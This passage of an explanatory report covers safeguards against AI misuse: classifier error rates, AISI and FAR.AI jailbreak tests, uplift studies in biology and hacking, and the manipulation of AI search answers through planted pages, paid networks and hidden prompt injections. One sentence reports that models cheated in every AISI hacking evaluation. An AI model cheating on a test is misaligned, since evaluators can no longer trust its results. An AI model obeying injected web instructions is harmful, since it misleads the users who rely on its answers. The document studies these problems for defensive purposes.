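The classifier in the example is still useful because it lets through 5 abusive prompts instead of 100 and interrupts only one legitimate prompt in a thousand. But a provider that banned an account after a single alarm would mostly ban innocent people, so it needs a second check, such as the second stage in Anthropic's system. If that check confirms 95 percent of the true alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 abusive and 10 legitimate prompts remain, so 90 percent of the remaining alarms are correct.

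That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two classifiers trained on the same examples often make related ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's judgments overlapped less with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' judgments did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers.

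Information about accounts also helps, because *b* varies between them. Among accounts where 1 prompt in 100 is abusive, the classifier in the example would be right about 91 percent of the prompts it flagged. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra refuses a wider range of risky hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

### Wider classifiers and more false positives

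Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

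The classifiers fired in just under 5 percent of sessions. That rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of requests in the earlier tests, since one session may contain many requests, but these classifiers clearly covered a much wider range of requests. At first they blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a retrained classifier passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not rely on it.

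Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only harmless material.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

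Developers can also train the model itself to refuse more often. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than the company wanted.

### Independent tests of how long a bypass takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two models released six months apart, using requests that could help someone misuse biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to bypass the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. But it found a universal jailbreak for each model, as it had for every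 system it had tested up to then.

The longer time does not apply to every model or subject. Companies put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, an AISI researcher said that the team needed about 30 minutes to bypass the safeguards on the latest models from some providers and about five hours for others. More capable models were not reliably harder to bypass. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

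The results from 2026 do not continue the steep rise:

- In February, AISI presented an automated technique that found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.
- In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, which was probably the same test.
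- In June, Anthropic said that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a short test but had not completed one. Anthropic's own bounty program had found none in more than 1,000 hours.

AISI's times of six hours for hacking in 2026 and seven hours for biology in 2025 cannot be compared directly. Its tools improved between the two tests, so an unchanged time might mean that the safeguards had become stronger.

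A few hours of expert work is a low barrier for a government or a well-funded criminal group. That barrier matters more if the provider can notice the attempt and fix the weakness before many people use it. Anthropic describes this as its goal because it doubts that anyone can completely prevent universal jailbreaks. Providers of open-weight models can't do this, and AISI found that people could cheaply remove those models' trained refusals.

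For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models in July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker with its tools would spend to find an attack that bypassed a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found no such attack for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at more than $14,000. The estimated cost was less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5.

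FAR.AI did not use every attack it knew, and it warns that a skilled attacker would often do better. The gap between the models is probably more informative than the amounts. Abusers switch models, as Zhipu did, so strong safeguards on two of the four reduce abuse only to the extent that the other two are less useful to the abuser.

### The marginal-risk argument

Tests of model safeguards measure how hard it is to get an answer from a model, but not how much harm the answer could do. If a search engine returns the same instructions, a model's refusal to give them does little to prevent harm.

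Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this the basis of a general method. They were writing about open-weight models and proposed judging them by marginal risk, the additional harm compared with what people can already do with existing technology. Their method has six steps, shown here with the invented case of a criminal who writes fake letters from a bank:

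1. Specify the threat: who would do what to whom. The criminal wants customers' passwords.
2. Establish the risk without the model. Criminals already copy such letters from one another.
3. Establish the existing defenses. Mail filters stop many of the letters, and banks can block suspicious payments.
4. Show evidence that the model adds risk, for instance that more people believe its letters.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the additional risk.
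6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the same reasoning to search and argues that anyone assessing a model that answers questions should compare it with existing web search.

According to a summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues often found the evidence for additional risk lacking, but they gave sexual images of real people, made without consent, as a clear case of new risk. They also warned that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police. They wrote that people should not assume a closed model is safer, because its safeguards can fail.

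Early experiments in biology supported the skeptics. In January 2024, the think tank RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. RAND's teams planned imaginary biological attacks, and OpenAI gave 50 biologists and 50 students questions about the steps involved. People with a model did slightly better in OpenAI's study, but neither study found a statistically significant difference. Both studies were small and tested 2023 models.

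### Biology: better on paper than in the laboratory

Three more recent studies, all using later models, give a mixed picture:

| Study | Participants | Task | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Practical laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
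| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Writing a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a workable one with models |

AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger here than the ratio of success rates. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a workable protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54 percent of the group with models had done so, or 2.7 times the success rate.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, let participants use several leading models from mid-2025 at once and work for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet, on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare the two groups. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But ten people did all the written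 and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. Some participants also had experience of testing models, which the average abuser lacks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together simulate how a laboratory produces a virus. The main measure was whether they finished the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did, and five of the 76 without. The models had no safety classifiers, so safeguards cannot explain the result.

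With only nine successes, the trial could not detect a moderate difference. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate of the internet group, so the models may have cut people's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubled them. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

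The problems participants had in the laboratory help explain the gap between the studies. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants could not tell they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Someone who has never handled cells in a dish may learn more from watching someone do it than from reading a correct description.

AISI reports that in its laboratory studies, novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Heavier users may have been more diligent, though. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between model use and success in the one task with enough successes to check.

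### Hacking: what the model can do alone

Most of the published evidence on hacking comes from tests of models working alone. In AISI's tests in early 2024, the best models completed just over 10 percent of the tasks that a person with less than a year of experience could do. By late 2025, the best models completed about half of them, and one model had completed a task that usually requires a decade of experience.

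In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

These tests leave out some obstacles that real attackers face. Digital Watch notes that the simulated networks had no staff defending them and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in every hacking evaluation it ran, which makes some scores hard to interpret.

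A test of a model alone can still provide evidence about uplift, because a novice can hand an agent the whole job. The novice's lack of skill then matters much less than it does in a laboratory, where a person still has to do the physical work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

OpenAI's tests of Astra in 2026 are the strongest evidence that models now offer more than search. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and wrote working code to exploit them. Search engines cannot do this, because a dork query only finds sites with a flaw that somebody has already described. OpenAI's tests used fuller access than ordinary customers get, so they show which capabilities the safeguards have to block, not what any user can obtain.

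Anthropic makes the same argument about biology, writing in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities "they could not find anywhere else". This is the company's own assessment, and no published laboratory trial has compared a model that strong with the internet alone.

### A baseline that keeps moving

One reply to this evidence, which Anthropic made after the Amazon report, is that the baseline now includes other models. The company found that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, described a similar reply in June 2026 to a researcher who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already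 public. These replies may well be right, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in making them.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates how serious a jailbreak is, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, however reliably it works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have scored high, but one that does so today would score 0 because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

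The method makes sense for a single jailbreak, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new model makes some harmful task 10 percent easier than the last. No release looks dangerous compared with the previous one, but after ten releases the task is 2.6 times as easy. Kapoor and colleagues' main comparison is with technology that existed before the models, so it does not have this problem.

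Developers use the narrower comparison most for open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download from other companies. OpenAI gave this comparison extra weight because it could do little about misuse after the release. The baseline set by existing open-weight models is rising. AISI found in 2026 that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

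*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because people can modify an open-weight model afterwards.

Web search is also becoming harder to use as a baseline. Google now shows AI-generated answers above many results, so Zhang and colleagues had to tell their internet group to avoid those answers. Hong and colleagues blocked models on the study's laptops and network. In 2026, few people search the web under these restrictions.

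A trial with three groups would separate the two comparisons. The first group would have the web without any AI, the second would have the web and a year-old open-weight model, and the third would have the newest hosted model with its safeguards on. The difference between the first two groups would show what AI outside any provider's control has already added to search. The difference between the second and third would show what the newest models add despite their safeguards.

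## Spam aimed at AI-generated answers

The AI-generated answers above Google's search results draw on web pages, which anyone can publish. A spammer who once tried to get a page to the top of the results can now try to get its claims into the answer, where people may read them without opening the page.

### From a question to an answer

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, studied ten services that answer questions from the web, including ChatGPT's search function and Google's AI Overviews, the answers above its results. Such a service works in three phases:

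1. Understanding. The service decides whether the question needs a web search. If it does, most services rewrite the question as one or more searches.
2. Retrieval. The service runs those searches on an engine such as Google or in its own database, scores the pages it finds and keeps the best.
3. Summarizing. The model writes an answer from those pages and usually lists some of them as sources.

When someone asks an AI service which shoes to buy for sore knees, it might search for "best running shoes knee pain" and recommend three brands based on a dozen pages. A manipulator can write pages to match the searches the service is likely to run, publish them on a site it tends to treat as reliable, or hide instructions to the model in them.

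False claims can also get into a model's training data. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report on the trade in AI recommendations, Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI center at a Chinese state research institute, says these are harder to deal with than false pages that a model reads while answering, because a search engine can delist pages but knowledge in a model is hard to remove.

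### Where optimization becomes abuse

Much generative engine optimization (GEO) is ordinary editing. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tested ten legitimate ways of rewriting a page so that language models rank it higher. Four of them, including simplifying the language and adding technical terms, barely raised rankings. Improving the content generally raised rankings most, but it also triggered a keyword-based spam filter more often than any other method, so a filter that simple would penalize honest publishers for good editing.

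*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes optimization from abuse by whether the content is true. The researchers had a model rewrite the same page twice with equally strong optimization, once keeping the facts and once adding a false claim. Chinese law distinguishes the two by disclosure. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows that rule and treats an unlabeled article that promotes a paying client as covert advertising, even if every word is accurate. Google forbids attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers, so its rule depends on purpose. A paid, accurate and unlabeled article about liver tablets would be acceptable under the first standard and abusive under the second. Under Google's rule, the outcome would depend on how a reviewer judged the article's purpose.

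### A thousand spam pages

To test whether the old kinds of spam still work, Chen and colleagues ran 11,800 searches on Google, some for illegal goods and some for trending topics. From the top 50 results for each search, they chose 1,000 pages that had used black-hat SEO, 200 for each of five methods such as cloaking and link farms. They then ran the same searches three times on each of nine of the ten services and checked whether the same page came up. They left out AI Overviews because Google did not show them consistently.

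| Phase | Share of the remaining attempts stopped | Left from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | about 15 |
| Summarizing | 85.2% | about 2 |

The three phases together stopped 99.78 percent of the attempts, most of them at retrieval. But the services did not necessarily recognize those pages as spam. Each page was in the test because it had ranked for one exact search on Google, and a slightly different search may not return it. When the researchers ran the services' rewritten searches on Google, 98.16 percent failed to return the spam page. A spammer with pages for many versions of a search would be much less affected by this rewriting.

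The test also looked only for one particular page, so it could have missed a different spam page that took its place. A second measurement partly fills this gap. For searches on illegal subjects, illegal pages made up an average of 4.9 percent of the pages the services retrieved, but only 0.9 percent of the sources they listed in the end.

ChatGPT let none of the 1,000 pages through, though in about three quarters of cases it never searched. It refused some of these queries on safety grounds, but more often it mistook the keywords for a statement and answered directly. The tests used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since replaced.

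Chen and colleagues then designed seven methods for AI answers. They set up 450 test websites promoting invented brands and asked the services for product recommendations, though ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the sites. The two best methods, one based on anticipating how a service rewords questions and the other on text layout, roughly doubled how often pages came up compared with untreated pages. To avoid polluting real search results, the researchers restricted the services to the test sites. The experiment therefore shows which test pages came up more often than others, but not whether any could have outranked pages on the rest of the web.

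### Planted claims and paid recommendations

A false claim gets into AI-generated answers more easily if nobody else has written about the subject. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated this in 2026 when he used his own little-visited website to publish an article about the best hot dog eaters among technology reporters, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then wrongly named him the winner of a hot dog championship in South Dakota.

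A second demonstration had more mixed results. Researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools cited the concept within a week, but that posts on other topics mostly failed. One likely reason is that an invented concept has no competing pages.

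Companies already use similar methods for profit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes how sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health, flooded a Reddit forum for "biohackers" with posts so that ChatGPT and Google would pick them up.

The most detailed evidence of paid manipulation comes from China. In March 2026 a national television program demonstrated a GEO service that got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious smart wristband within days. Tang and colleagues then traced one such business. They paid a vendor for two articles about a company that did not exist, noted which accounts published them, and followed the names of other clients from account to account.

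The researchers found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analyzed had published about 466,000 promotional articles. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, so the articles were almost certainly not meant for subscribers. Apart from the accounts behind the two purchased articles, the researchers inferred which accounts belonged to the network from publishing patterns, such as several accounts writing about the same obscure brand within a day. A manual check of a sample of Bilibili accounts supported the inference in 92 percent of cases.

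In October 2026 the researchers put shoppers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2 percent. Counting every page that named the client raises it to 20 percent, but that figure must include honest coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin cited the network most, largely through a publishing platform that Baidu runs. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace directly to one of the accounts.

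In a second set of questions, answers named the network's client 52 percent of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68 percent of the time. These results do not show that the articles caused the recommendations. Clients that published more did not appear more often, and whether an answer named the client depended mostly on the product category. In the first set, answers named the client 59 percent of the time when a cited page named it and 15 percent of the time otherwise, but a genuinely popular brand would produce the same pattern.

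One claim can be traced from the articles to AI-generated answers. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle maker. Many ranked it as the "king" in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from an article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the bicycle maker's title to commercial promotion.

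### Instructions hidden in pages

Mark Riedl's white-on-white note to Bing in 2023 was a harmless demonstration of indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions to a model in material it reads for somebody else. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for actual uses of the technique in 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive. They added results from two services that scan the internet and confirmed about 15,400 cases. In the archive, about one page in 125,000 contained such instructions.

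A minority of the hidden instructions, about 1,500, were marketing that tried to improve somebody's reputation. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, apparently to disrupt automated readers. The researchers then tested 13 models in 5,200 trials. Small models that received the page as plain text followed the instructions up to 8 percent of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

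Google searched several versions of the same archive and found businesses trying to make assistants promote them. One of the more elaborate attempts seemed to come from automated SEO software. Google also reported a 32 percent rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers attempts to steal data or delete files, so the rise is weak evidence about spam. The security company Forcepoint ran its own search, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes the company as saying that templates shared across websites point to organized tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

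Spam can also reach an assistant through its user. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants store facts about a user between conversations, so one click could affect recommendations weeks later. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software and website plugins made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft's count does not show how often assistants followed the instruction.

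### Fake phone numbers and a false identity

Criminals also use AI answers to defraud people. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI answers had sent people to fake call centers posing as airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) described travelers who had lost thousands of dollars this way.

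This resembles the technical support fraud that DeBlasio and colleagues found in Bing's advertisements. Bing could ban ads for third-party support, but nobody can ban questions about an airline's phone number. That question has one correct answer, so a service could accept only a number listed on the airline's own website. This would be much harder for a question about the best liver tablets.

The FBI says that an Oregon man used poisoned Google AI Overviews to convince women that he played in the NFL. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. People often look up a stranger's story before they trust it, and in this case Google's AI answers supported the lie.

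### What the defenses have achieved

Google relies mainly on its existing spam rules. PPC Land (2026) reported that on May 15, 2026, Google clarified that these rules also cover AI-generated answers, without adding new ones. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that the June spam update also reached AI answers, and discusses work from Cornell Tech on why the manipulation is hard to stop at its source. The reports of fake phone numbers came out in September and October, so the change did not end the problem, but no published before-and-after count shows whether the problem shrank.

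Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that hidden instructions are "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Microsoft filters known patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside text, and lets people inspect and delete what its assistant Copilot remembers. It says that several manipulations people had reported earlier no longer work, but it gives no success rate. A filter for known patterns also has the same weakness as the blacklists of dork queries.

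The best evidence on OpenAI comes from Chen and colleagues' tests. ChatGPT ignored the unknown test sites, and its share of links to highly ranked domains was nearly 50 percent higher than Google's. A preference for established domains should stop many throwaway spam sites, but it does much less against posts on Reddit or articles on a large content platform. There a spammer benefits from the host's reputation, as the sponsored sections of newspapers did in Google's results.

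Once a false page gets past retrieval, the later safeguards are weak. Zheng and colleagues gave three open-weight models five sources per question, one of which contained a well-written false claim. The attack succeeded 55.7 percent of the time, counting a hedged repetition of the claim as half a success. Three general-purpose safety filters lowered this by at most 3.2 percentage points. Two of them look for harmful content and do not flag a polite false statement about a product. The third checks whether an answer agrees with its sources, so it does not catch a false claim repeated from one of them.

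Zheng and colleagues trained a small detector that cut the success rate by 26.5 points, to about 29 percent, with almost no loss in answer quality. It also worked on false pages written by a different model. But the researchers trained and tested it on artificial examples, and real spammers would change their writing once a detector started to block them.

China's GEO trade changed after the television program. On Bilibili, articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50 percent of the network's promotional articles in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall. Beijing Youth Daily found that vendors had stopped offering to influence AI answers and now spoke of improving the "accuracy" with which models understood a brand. Tang and colleagues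 recommend that platforms and assistants look for coordination between accounts, such as copied titles and simultaneous posts, because it persisted while the articles' format changed.

### How far this repeats early web spam

The methods closely resemble those of older search spam. Spammers once filled pages with likely search words, and now they can write for the searches that a model is likely to generate. They hide instructions as they once hid text, and they use networks of accounts for some of the purposes that link farms served. In April 2024 Schneier and Donath predicted an industry that would manipulate AI answers for its clients, and less than two years later Microsoft found free plugins for doing this.

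The reader's position has changed more, because someone looking at ten links can skip a bad one, whereas a model blends its sources into one answer. In Zheng and colleagues' test, four of the five sources were unaltered, but the false one still shaped the answer more than half the time. But a model can also add context that a list of links does not. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants about a stock-advisory firm that the network promoted, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalized the firm.

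Microsoft and Chen et al. both warn that users trust AI answers without checking them, but neither measured how often. Even a reader who checks the listed sources may be misled, because several of them can come from the same paid campaign. In 2011, a spammer still needed visitors to click through to an online pharmacy, but a brand that pays for a mention in an AI answer may profit without a click. Researchers can therefore no longer find all of this spam by following links. They also have to ask each question several times, because answers vary. In tests by Tang et al., three runs of the same question on the same assistant agreed on whether to name the client only 71 percent of the time.

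The customers also differ from those of earlier search spam. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found that at most a fifth of it promoted ordinary goods and services, compared with 96 percent of the articles for lesser-known brands in the GEO network. Cutting off payments or seizing domains would make little sense against a company that sells real bicycles. Regulators can fine such a company under advertising law, which is a real threat to an identifiable business, but the company may not know how its agency gets results. Tang and colleagues suggest that regulators target the agencies and their pools of accounts.
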